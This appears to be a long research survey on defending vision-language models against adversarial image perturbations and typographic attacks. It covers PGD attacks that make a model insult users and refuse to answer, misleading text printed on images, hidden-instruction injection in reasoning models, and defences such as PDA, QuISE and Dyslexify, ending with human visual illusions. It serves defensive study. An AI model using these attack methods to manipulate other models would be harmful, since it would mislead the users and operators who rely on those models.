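In the first test, the researchers took a photograph of baseball players and added text containing an insult to the user and a refusal to answer. They then ran 300 steps of PGD at 16/255 to make the model repeat that text. In the specification, they stated that text in the image would not influence the answer and asked for a description of everything else. They also began the model's reply with an accurate description of the players, so the model could comply by stopping there. The specification was already in the prompt when they ran PGD, so the attacker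 could take it into account.

The table gives the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the attacker's text. Each figure is an average of two runs.

| Model | Specification | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | no | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | yes | 2.9 | attack succeeded |
| FARE | no | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| FARE | yes | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Delta2 | no | 13.5 | 12.4 |
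| Delta2 | yes | 21.2 | 21.1 |

With LLaVA, the attack succeeded only when the specification was in the prompt, but the specification may not have caused this. Without it, the mean loss over two runs was 2.0 with a standard deviation of 2.6, so the runs must have ended at about 0.2 and 3.8, and one of them had nearly succeeded. With FARE, the specification made almost no difference by step 300.

The specification clearly helped Delta2, and its two runs barely differed. But the attack on Delta2 had already failed without the specification, so adding it only made the attack fail by a wider margin. The specification did not turn a successful attack into a failed one in any of the three models.

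The benefit also depended on the prepared description, without which the specification added no robustness to any model. When McDonald and colleagues replaced the description with random words, the specification raised Delta2's loss at step 300 only from 11.3 to 12.3. They take this as evidence that Delta2 was following the instruction, since only the accurate description gave it a way to comply by stopping. In practice, an operator would need to know what the picture shows to write an accurate description in advance.

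### Repeating the right answer

In a second test, McDonald's team asked the model for one word about an object, such as its shape. For a soccer ball, the attacker tried to get the answer "Cube". The prompt told the model to defer to the text if the image conflicted with it, and the text was "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", repeated K times. The team ran 12 attacks, targeting the colour, shape and texture of the objects in four images, and counted the PGD steps each needed to succeed, up to a limit of 100.

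| Model | Budget | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 64/255, five repetitions multiplied the number of steps by 1.2 for LLaVA, 1.4 for FARE and 2.5 for Delta2. FARE gained about eight steps at 16/255 but fewer than three at 64/255. The smaller differences are uncertain because each average covers only 12 attacks. For example, FARE's averages at 16/255 have standard errors of about seven steps.

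The test measures delay, and an attacker who has the model's weights can run more steps. It also does not measure how often the model was right during the attack, because an attack counts as unsuccessful until the model outputs the target word. A model that called the ball "square" would count as resisting "Cube".

The repeated sentence also differs from a warning because it contains the correct answer, so a model could respond correctly without using the picture. A model that defers to the text would be wrong on a clean image if the sentence were false. Part of the delay came from adding text of any kind. In a small check with one image and two runs, the attack on Delta2 at 64/255 took 15.5 steps with no added text and between 18.0 and 37.5 with random words. McDonald and colleagues point out that random words helped less, and less consistently, than the true sentence.

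A budget of 64/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to a quarter of the full scale. Successful attacks on Delta2 visibly turned the ball into a cuboid, and the cuboid was more convincing when the specification was in the prompt. McDonald and colleagues see this as a sign that the specification forces the attacker to produce real visual evidence. But in some of the pictures, a person might not call the object round either.

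### Reasoning about attacked images

Attack-Bard is a set of 200 photographs, similar to those in ImageNet, that researchers attacked at 16/255. They computed the perturbations on several other models and designed them to transfer to Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Zaremba and colleagues gave these images to o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, and found that more reasoning consistently improved its robustness. McDonald and colleagues read the results as showing that the attacks' success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. More reasoning also made o1-v more accurate on the unaltered photographs, so part of this improvement may be unrelated to the attack.

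McDonald's team used the same 200 images to compare direct answers with chain-of-thought answers, in which the model describes the picture before it chooses a label. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 labels. Two much larger models, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, chose from 1,000, so their accuracy is not comparable with the LLaVA models' accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a change on attacked images at least as large as the one observed if reasoning made no difference.

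| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning | p-value, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 0.042 |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% | 0.0046 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0045 |
| Llama 90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% | 0.013 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked images only if the model has had adversarial training. This conclusion depends on their significance threshold of 0.01. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the gains of LLaVA and Qwen would also be significant. Reasoning corrected a net 13 images for LLaVA, 19 for FARE and 22 for Delta2. The p-values compare each model's gain with zero rather than with the other models' gains, and a difference of six images is weak evidence that reasoning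 helps FARE more than LLaVA.

Comparing the gap between clean and attacked accuracy with and without reasoning shows more directly whether reasoning removes the effect of the attack. With reasoning, the gap grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points for LLaVA, from 36.5 to 41.0 for Llama, and from 44.0 to 49.5 for Qwen. For FARE, it stayed at 5.5. Delta2 was equally accurate on clean and attacked images before any reasoning, so its 11-point gain is an ordinary improvement in recognition.

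Reasoning raised the accuracy of all three LLaVA models by 15% to 18% of its starting value, on both clean and attacked images. The robust models gained more percentage points on attacked images because they started with higher accuracy. Reasoning therefore seems to help a model make better use of what its encoder provides, whether or not the image was attacked.

A further experiment separated image description from reasoning. Each of the three LLaVA models described the attacked images in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, chose labels from the descriptions alone. For a photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. FARE described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. Delta2 described a black bird, possibly a duck, and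 Claude chose "redshank" with a little reasoning and the correct "American coot" with a lot.

Across all the images, more reasoning did not make Claude more accurate when it worked from LLaVA's descriptions. A warning that the image had been attacked could have made Claude doubt that it showed a swimmer, but nothing in the description suggested a coot.

McDonald's team also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a VLM trained to reason at length. They retrained its vision encoder with FARE's method to make it robust, and fixed the number of reasoning tokens for each answer. Thousands of reasoning tokens significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only when the encoder was robust. For a picture of a weevil, for example, the robust version's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times, and its answer was correct. The original version's reasoning mentioned the snout four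 times and described it as absent, and its answer was wrong.

### Does training on attacks explain the gains?

McDonald and colleagues propose the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation at the time of answering helps more when the components of the attacked data are closer to what the model met in training. A model has to make sense of an attacked image before it can apply an instruction to it. If it has trained on attacked images and on instructions, it may be able to combine the two, even if nobody trained it to follow a security specification on an attacked image.

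Several results support this. Delta2 gained the most from the repeated sentence, even relative to its starting point. FARE gained more when the attacker's budget was closer to the budget used in FARE's training. Model size does not explain the pattern, because Llama and Qwen did badly on attacked images despite having ten times as many parameters as LLaVA. Bhagwatkar and colleagues likewise found that LLaVA was no more robust overall with a 13-billion-parameter language model than with a 7-billion-parameter one.

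In the InternVL experiments, the models that started out most robust did not always benefit most from reasoning. The researchers trained several versions of the encoder with different budgets. Versions trained with smaller budgets, such as 4/255, were more accurate on attacked images with a single reasoning token but gained less from further reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that training had already captured most of the possible gain.

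The researchers also have no separate measure of how close attacked data is to the training data, which the hypothesis relies on, so they judge it by the budgets used in training and in the attack. Delta2 differs from LLaVA in both its encoder and its instruction tuning, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. The InternVL comparison is cleaner because only the encoder changed.

One experiment by Bhagwatkar and colleagues counts against the idea that the right content only has to survive in the vectors, by whatever means. That idea would explain most of the same results without training on attacks. The researchers built VLMs with two vision encoders and attacked only the image that went to one of them, so the language model still received an undamaged description from the other. With DINOv2 attacked and CLIP intact, the caption score on COCO fell from 113.8 to 6.0. With DINOv2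 attacked and SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, intact, it fell from 125.9 to 25.2. The language model mostly failed to use the undamaged description, presumably because nothing in its training had taught it to prefer one encoder when the two disagree.

This would be a good setting to test a warning. A prompt could tell the model which encoder's vectors to distrust, and the model would have a reliable source to fall back on. Another useful test would combine reasoning with the noise Malik and colleagues added to images, which partly restores an ordinary CLIP encoder's vectors. If reasoning then helped ordinary LLaVA as much as it helps FARE, adversarial training would not be the only way to make reasoning useful.

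### When longer reasoning helps the attacker

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) object in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that research on the benefits of reasoning assumes the attacker cannot see the reasoning. They tested 12 open reasoning models on text tasks. In one task, the model had to follow a main instruction and ignore a second one hidden in the data. When the researchers judged only the final answers, longer reasoning helped. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored about 35% of the hidden instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000.

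When they judged the reasoning itself, the trend reversed. The share of cases in which the reasoning of another model, R1-Qwen-14B, stayed free of the attacker's content fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something harmful, the probability that this happens within L tokens is at least

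1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000.

This is less of a problem for an image classifier, because a model that considers "cube" in its reasoning and then answers "round" has still given the right answer. The objection matters more if the model can call tools while it reasons, since it could then act on a mistaken belief about the picture before giving its final answer. McDonald and colleagues reply that their gains needed relatively little extra computation, and that repeating a sentence in the prompt does not lengthen the model's reasoning.

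More reasoning doesn't always help, even when it is hidden. In their text tasks, Zaremba and colleagues found that at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. In those cases the model seemed stuck in unproductive loops. They also describe attacks that cause a model to reason less, which makes it easier to fool.

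### Asking the question differently

Text in the prompt can also help without mentioning an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cui and colleagues that proposes adding context drawn from the image to the prompt. This can help only to the extent that the step extracting the context resists the attack, because a false description would reinforce the error.

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, break the question up instead. The name stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation:

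1. A language model that does not receive the image rewrites the user's question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions, each about one visible fact.
3. The VLM answers all 15 questions. The language model combines each set of three into one answer, and the majority among the five answers wins.

If an attack makes a VLM choose "jeans" over "t-shirt", for instance, one of the simpler questions might be which part of the body the garment covers. The attacker computed the perturbation to change the answer to one question, so the model may still answer the others correctly.

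The table gives accuracy for LLaVA with seven billion parameters under PGD at 2/255. ImageNet-D is a set of artificial pictures that show familiar objects in unusual conditions. The paraphrasing row gives results for an earlier method that takes a vote over ten rewordings of the question.

| Method | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
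| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| Paraphrasing only | 85.0% | 45.2% | 63.8% | 27.6% |
| Chain of thought | – | 51% | – | 53% |
| JPEG compression of the image | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| FARE encoder | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |

On VQAv2, PDA recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the attack without reducing clean accuracy. On ImageNet-D it also raised clean accuracy by 13 points, so part of its gain on attacked images probably comes from better recognition in general. Paraphrasing alone made hardly any difference, which is hard to reconcile with the substantial gains that Bhagwatkar and colleagues got from rewording questions.

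On ImageNet-D, chain-of-thought reasoning more than doubled the accuracy of a model with no adversarial training, which looks like a counterexample to McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis. The attack's small budget makes this less surprising, because the hypothesis predicts larger gains when attacked images stay close to ordinary ones. On VQAv2, chain of thought added only about six points.

The attacks in these tests also seem rather weak. When Xu and colleagues raised the budget to 8/255, undefended LLaVA still answered 39% of VQAv2 questions correctly. It answered none correctly under Malik and colleagues' ensemble attack at the same budget. PDA scored 72% at 8/255, but a stronger attack might lower that figure considerably, as one did for the warnings.

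Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about PDA and averaged the loss over many paraphrases, many decompositions, or both. PDA kept between 70% and 74% accuracy on VQAv2. The attack that averaged over both reduced accuracy the least, even though it accounted for more of the defence than the others, so the researchers had probably not found the most damaging perturbations.

PDA works on models whose weights are private, because it needs only their answers. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5 images attacked using LLaVA, PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 81% to 90%. That comparison does not include clean images, so the gain may not be specific to attacks. The full method is slow, taking 15.5 seconds per image on ImageNet-D with the larger LLaVA model, compared with 4.5 seconds for a direct answer. A shorter version that only votes over five rewordings took 5.5 seconds. It raised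 the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy under attack from 26.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D, where its rewordings could also change how the prompt described the possible answers.

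## Misleading text written on an image

In a typographic attack, an attacker puts misleading words on an image so that the model bases its answer on the words instead of the picture. Goh and colleagues described this attack in 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When they put a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, although most of the apple was still visible.

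If awareness of an attack helps at all, it should help against misleading text written on an image. People and most VLMs can read the text, which covers a small area and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. A prompt can also refer to the text directly, for example by telling the model to ignore any writing.

The words also mislead the model through their meaning. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested this with two vision-language models on 600 attacked images. Accuracy averaged 57.1% on these images and 88.9% on the clean versions. Changes that left the words readable, such as a new font or a slight rotation, raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Deleting the words, garbling them or replacing them with neutral ones raised it to 86.6%.

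*SCAM* (2025) evaluated 99 VLMs and found an average accuracy loss of 26% under typographic attack, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests stickers against household robots. The loss varies a lot with the training data. One CLIP model's accuracy in *SCAM* fell from 99.1% to 68.4%, while another with the same architecture but different training data fell only from 98.4% to 91.8%.

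### Why CLIP has no place for a warning

CLIP compares an image's vector with the vectors of candidate captions, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod", and chooses the caption whose vector is most similar. The vision encoder takes only the image as input, so a user who knows about misleading text written on the image can't give the encoder that information.

CLIP learned to match captions with images, not to follow instructions, so adding a warning to the captions is unlikely to correct its answer. Suppose the similarity is 0.25 for the apple caption and 0.30 for the iPod caption. Adding "this image contains misleading text" to both would probably change the two scores by similar amounts, and the iPod caption would still score higher.

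More specific captions help CLIP handle misleading text. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) printed a wrong class name on 500 ImageNet pictures and first gave CLIP two captions, one naming the true class and one naming the written class. They then added captions that mentioned the writing, such as one describing an image of a cat with the word "dog" written on it. They report gains of 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. The image vectors were the same in both tests, so they must already have contained information about both the object and the word. But writing these captions requires knowing which word is on the picture, not just that someone attacked it.

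In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) examined what CLIP's vision encoder represents at each layer. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the written class name with over 99% accuracy in every model they tested. In the smallest model, the strength of one head's attention to the image also signalled whether text was present, distinguishing pictures with added words from the originals with an AUROC of 0.887. Heads of this kind carry the words into the image vector rather than making CLIP discount them, and CLIP is more robust to misleading text when some of these heads are switched off.

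*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a different design, in which the vision encoder takes a written instruction along with the image, so a warning about misleading text can affect how it encodes the image. Instructing it to ignore text made it more robust to stickers naming the wrong class.

### Telling a VLM to ignore the words

Cheng and colleagues also attacked the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. They used 1,570 pictures with multiple-choice questions about objects, colours, quantities and everyday knowledge, and printed a wrong answer on each picture. They tested different prompts, each with and without an added request to be "unaffected by typographic texts". The table gives LLaVA's accuracy.

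| Prompt | Clean | Attacked | Clean, told to ignore text | Attacked, told to ignore text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.3% | 45.2% | – | – |
| Focus on visual details, answer directly | 88.6% | 57.0% | 87.1% | 57.1% |
| Describe the image first | 93.4% | 69.3% | 93.0% | 77.3% |
| Describe it in detail, then add what is missing | 92.3% | 74.0% | 92.0% | 78.1% |

The attack lowered LLaVA's score by 42 points with the ordinary prompt. Asking the model to focus on visual details recovered 12 of those points, and asking for descriptions recovered up to 17 more. Telling it to ignore the text added another four to eight points, but only when it described the picture first.

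When LLaVA had to answer directly, the instruction to ignore text did almost nothing. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy narrowed by about 1.5 points because clean accuracy fell, though Cheng and colleagues count this as an improvement. A description probably helps because it puts the picture's content into words that LLaVA can use when choosing an answer. Some of the gain is unrelated to the attack, since descriptions also raised clean accuracy by about five points.

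The best prompt still left a 14-point gap. Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks*, likewise found that no model they tested regained its original accuracy when told to ignore the text. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, improved the most and LLaVA improved slightly, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 got worse.

The misleading text appeared in white bands above and below each picture, so it covered nothing. GPT-4V's accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 66.0% when the bands named a randomly chosen wrong class. It fell to 31.8% when GPT-4V had chosen the wrong class and written a sentence to make it convincing. For a picture of an old car, for example, GPT-4V wrote that the maker was reviving an old design.

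### Newer models

Lu and colleagues tested a similar kind of prompt on four VLMs from 2024 and 2025. The model first inspects the image for suspicious text or logos, then receives the question along with the results of that inspection. The prompt corrected only 18.8% to 29.2% of the errors that the attacks caused. It also turned 2.3% to 13.0% of the right answers on attacked images into wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini did slightly worse overall with the prompt than without it.

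This is a much smaller benefit than Cheng and colleagues found. The attacks were different, and more than half of Lu and colleagues' attacked images came from Qraitem and colleagues' benchmark, which is particularly hard. The prompts also differed. Cheng and colleagues had the model describe the picture before answering, while the inspection prompt has it write about the text first, which may make the attacker's words more prominent.

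Simple attacks have become much less effective against some models. GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of questions correctly on photographs with real handwritten notes, but only 54.8% on the Qraitem benchmark.

*Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested attacks on models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The models had to judge whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. The researchers did not test the effect of a warning, but their results show that a model can read different words equally well and still treat them differently.

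In one attack, the researchers printed a made-up file path containing the word "fake" on real photographs. Among photographs that the models had previously judged correctly, this changed the verdict in 79.5% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 97.4% for Claude Sonnet 5. Printing two random words changed it in only 6.7% and 8.9% of cases. Printing a path containing "real" on AI-generated pictures succeeded in only 17.4% and 13.8%. In one example, a model accepted a path implying AI generation as evidence but dismissed one implying authenticity as misleading. They conclude that a model can recognise text on an image without accepting it as evidence.

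In 42 of 48 comparisons, the attack succeeded more often when the same model reasoned before answering. When an instruction to answer "fake" was printed on real photographs, reasoning raised the success rate against Qwen3.8 from 35.3% to 91.8%. In the experiments on perturbations, by contrast, reasoning generally raised accuracy. The difference may be because readable words give the model an argument for the wrong answer, which it can then develop.

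The task may exaggerate the problem. Even without an attack, the models were poor at recognising AI-generated pictures (GPT-5.4 identified 48.7% of them), so they had little visual evidence to weigh against the text. A photograph with a file path printed across it is also visibly edited, which might be some reason to doubt the photograph.

### Replacing the words

QuISE, the defence that Lu and colleagues propose, removes the misleading meaning from the image instead of asking the model to disregard it:

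1. The VLM reads the text on the image, and a separate text-recognition program locates it.
2. The VLM selects the pieces of text that might affect its answer to the question.
3. QuISE erases them and makes two edited images, with a different replacement in each. The replacement words have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
4. The VLM answers the question for both edited images. If the two answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the VLM's answer for the original image.

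For the apple image, QuISE might replace "iPod" with "theory" in one copy and "custom" in the other. If the VLM answers "apple" both times, that becomes the final answer. QuISE only has to identify which words could affect the answer, and it never determines whether the image was attacked.

The table gives results for 8,558 attacked images. The fifth column gives the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE corrected, and the last column gives the share of correct answers on attacked images that it changed to wrong ones.

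| Model | No defence | Inspection prompt | QuISE | Errors corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

On clean images with questions that required no reading, QuISE changed none of 9,006 predictions from right to wrong. It works with models whose weights are private, but each image takes several runs of the VLM. It was tested on existing attacks, not against an attacker who knows about QuISE and tries, for example, to hide the text from the program that locates it.

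### Changing how CLIP handles text

Dyslexify switches off some of the attention heads in CLIP's vision encoder that pass information from the picture's patches to the class token, which becomes the image vector. Hufe and colleagues printed words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the patches with words. Starting with the head that gave those patches the largest share, they switched heads off one at a time, keeping each change only if it raised accuracy on attacked images. They stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row failed to help. In the smallest model, this switched off eight of 144 heads.

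Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, changes the captions instead. It adds a token before each class name and leaves both encoders unchanged. The token is the closest thing to a warning that CLIP can receive, but it is learned rather than written by a person. Azuma and Matsui train it on labelled images with misleading words, so that each image matches the caption for the depicted object better than the caption for the written one.

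Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, compared these two methods with their own, which uses a different way of finding the heads that carry text. They also tested a version with an internal flag. It measures the size φ of a head's contribution to the class token and suppresses the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on clean images without text, and θ is a threshold. The table gives average accuracy for five CLIP models. The attacked figures are averages over three sets of photographs with misleading notes.

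| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 51.9% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads always suppressed | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads suppressed when flagged | 81.4% | 71.0% |

Using the flag recovered most of the small loss on clean images but lost three points on attacked ones. As with the internal signals used to correct CLIP against perturbations, the correction comes from changing the computation, and the flag mainly limits the side effects of that change.

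An even simpler method did better than Dyslexify in Hufe and colleagues' own tests. They used a text-recognition program to find the words on each image, then blurred them heavily. On pictures from 100 ImageNet classes with printed words, this raised the largest model's accuracy from 61.9% to 80.8%, compared with 78.6% for Dyslexify. Blurring also beat Dyslexify on the other four models, and it changed clean accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. Dyslexify's advantage is that it adds no computation when the model is in use.

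Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically against Dyslexify, arguing that this is not feasible because nobody can compute gradients through the choice of words. This argument seems too strong, because an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works. Qraitem and colleagues created their most effective attacks without gradients.

Dyslexify may also help VLMs less than it helps CLIP, because it protects only the class token, while models such as LLaVA also use the vectors of individual patches. But *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar intervention on VLMs' vision encoders substantially improved their question answering under attack.

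### When the task requires reading

These repairs do little harm when the task doesn't depend on words in the image. Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to pictures of skin lesions, which lowered a medical CLIP model's accuracy at recognising melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall, because diagnosing a lesion does not involve reading.

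QuISE can fail when the VLM needs the text to answer correctly, as with a road sign. Suppose a VLM has to read a speed limit of 60. The number affects the answer, so QuISE replaces it in both copies. If the VLM then gives two different answers, or none, QuISE correctly falls back on 60. But if the VLM guesses 50 from the look of the street both times, the answers agree and QuISE returns the wrong limit.

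Lu and colleagues measured this loss on clean photographs with questions that require reading. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its score. With only one edited image, which leaves no second answer to compare, it kept just 40%. Deleting the words instead of replacing them made the model slightly more accurate on attacked images, but it kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of its reading score.

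Dyslexify reduces a model's ability to read text in every image. On a test of recognising printed words from a short list, the accuracy of the second smallest of the five CLIP models fell from 65.8% to 35.5%. Losses across all five models and both versions of the test ranged from about 8 to 30 points, and the two smallest models lost the most. Hufe and colleagues recommend the altered models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading text. Suppressing heads only in flagged images would not necessarily help the model read signs, because the flag responds to text whether or not it is misleading.

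Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image vector, so an operator can leave out its token when the task requires reading, but the attack then works again. Someone has to decide in advance whether the words in an image are evidence or a distraction, even though a single street scene may contain both a genuine sign and a misleading sticker.

None of these methods can recover a number that the attacker has painted over. A stop sign with "60" written on it still has its shape and colour, but if an attacker changes a speed-limit sign from 30 to 80, the picture may contain no trace of the original limit.

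### Perturbations that nobody can read

The repairs work because the misleading words can be separated from the object. QuISE can replace the words without changing the apple, and Dyslexify can switch off heads that carry text while barely affecting object recognition. When a perturbation covers the whole image, a defender has no words to replace and no separate region to mask. The perturbation can also change the encoder's output so much that the vectors no longer describe the picture, whereas Cheng and colleagues' captions recovered the object from CLIP's ordinary image vectors.

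Asking for a description before the answer helped LLaVA with misleading words. The same approach might help against adversarial examples, mainly in models with robust encoders, whose vectors still represent the picture during an attack. With an ordinary encoder, the attack would make the description wrong too.

Typographic attacks also show that a model can misidentify an object even when the picture's content is preserved. The models in these tests could read the misleading words and often still had the information needed to identify the object, yet the inspection prompt corrected less than a third of their errors. Even if an encoder kept a perturbation perfectly separate from the picture, the language model would still have to give more weight to the picture.

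## Visual illusions that persist after the truth is known

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. The fins open outwards on one line and fold back on the other, and the line with the outward fins looks longer. It still looks longer after a person measures both lines with a ruler and learns that they are equal. If asked which line is longer, the person says they are the same length, because they trust the ruler over the appearance.

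A visual illusion that persists after the viewer knows the truth is the nearest human parallel to a vision system with information that an image is misleading. In an illusion made of lines, knowing the truth changes the viewer's answer but not how the lines look.

### Whether knowledge changes what people see

Zenon Pylyshyn's *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999) gives the best-known account of such cases. He argued that an early stage of vision is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that its computation does not draw on what the person believes, wants or expects. Beliefs can have an effect before this stage, by directing attention to part of a scene, and after it, when the person decides what the scene contains. The Müller-Lyer illusion supports this thesis well, because observers still see the lines as different lengths when they firmly believe the lines are equal.

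Many psychologists disagreed and published experiments in which beliefs, desires or actions seemed to change how things look. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl reviewed this work in 2016, in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception*, and found none of it convincing. In one experiment, people holding a wide rod judged a gap to be narrower than people without a rod did. Firestone and Scholl had repeated it, but asked people to report the width by adjusting a second gap. If the rod made gaps look narrower, it should have affected both gaps equally and the effects should have cancelled out. The difference remained, so they concluded that the rod had changed people's judgements and not what they saw.

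Participants may also guess what an experimenter hopes to find. In earlier studies, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. In 2009, Frank Durgin and colleagues told some participants that the backpack contained equipment for measuring muscle activity, and the effect disappeared in that group. Beliefs about an experiment can evidently change what people report even if they don't change what people see.

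The strongest evidence against Pylyshyn's thesis probably comes from studies of colour. In 2006, Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked grey. They made it slightly blue, as if a grey banana still looked a little yellow to them. Defenders of the thesis can reply that long exposure to yellow bananas may have formed an association between bananas and yellow within the visual system, in which case the association is not a belief.

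Experience may affect the Müller-Lyer illusion too. In 1966, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits reported that its strength varied greatly between societies. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich later argued that growing up in a particular environment can alter the illusion, although learning the truth about it does not. Dorsa Amir and Firestone disputed the effect of environment in 2025, partly because some other animals also seem to experience the illusion. If McCauley and Henrich are right, growing up in a particular environment is like adversarial training, which changes a network's weights, while learning the truth is like flagging an input as adversarial, which leaves the weights unchanged.

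### Asking a model how a picture looks and what is true

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested whether knowledge affects VLMs in the same way. The experiment used 25 classical illusions and two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Both models had probably met the famous figures in training, together with explanations of them, so they might have answered from memory without using the picture. Watanabe therefore made 300 new drawings, with varied colours, sizes and positions, in three conditions:

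- The normal drawings show the illusion.
- The reversed drawings change the misleading elements. Swapping the Müller-Lyer fins, for example, should make the other line look longer.
- The control drawings leave the misleading elements out, so two equal lines also look equal. For 11 of the illusions, half of the control drawings contain a real difference of 10%, such as one line that is longer.

Watanabe asked about each drawing in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer lines, the prompts contained:

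1. a false statement that the line that normally looks shorter is in fact slightly longer
2. only the question
3. a warning not to let appearances fool the model
4. a question about the physical fact, namely which line is actually longer
5. a statement that the picture is an illusion
6. the kind of illusion
7. the name of the illusion
8. the truth, that the lines are the same length.

All the prompts except the fourth asked which line looks longer. The model had to reply with one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe used three wordings of each prompt and asked each wording 16 times. Both models answered with and without thinking (reasoning in text before the reply), giving 460,800 answers in all.

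The table compares answers about the physical fact with answers about appearance after Watanabe had stated the truth. An illusion answer is the one people typically give when describing how the figure looks. Sonnet's 81% is an average calculated from the published results for each illusion.

| Model | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, appearance | Side choices that followed the illusion, appearance | Illusions where the drawing had a clear effect, appearance |
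|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 55% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking | 3% | 81% | 77% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 81% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 85% | 16 of 25 |

Except for Haiku without thinking, the models almost always answered correctly when asked about the physical fact. When asked about appearance, they mostly gave the illusion answer, even though the prompt had just stated the truth, much as a person who has measured the lines still sees the illusion.

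### What the control drawings rule out

The share of illusion answers can be misleading. The prompt that stated the truth continued with "Even so, which line looks longer?", which encourages the model to pick a line instead of answering "same". A model that always picked the top line would give the illusion answer on half of the drawings, even if the illusion had no effect on it.

For the 13 illusions with two sides to choose from, Watanabe therefore left out the "same" answers and calculated

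D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

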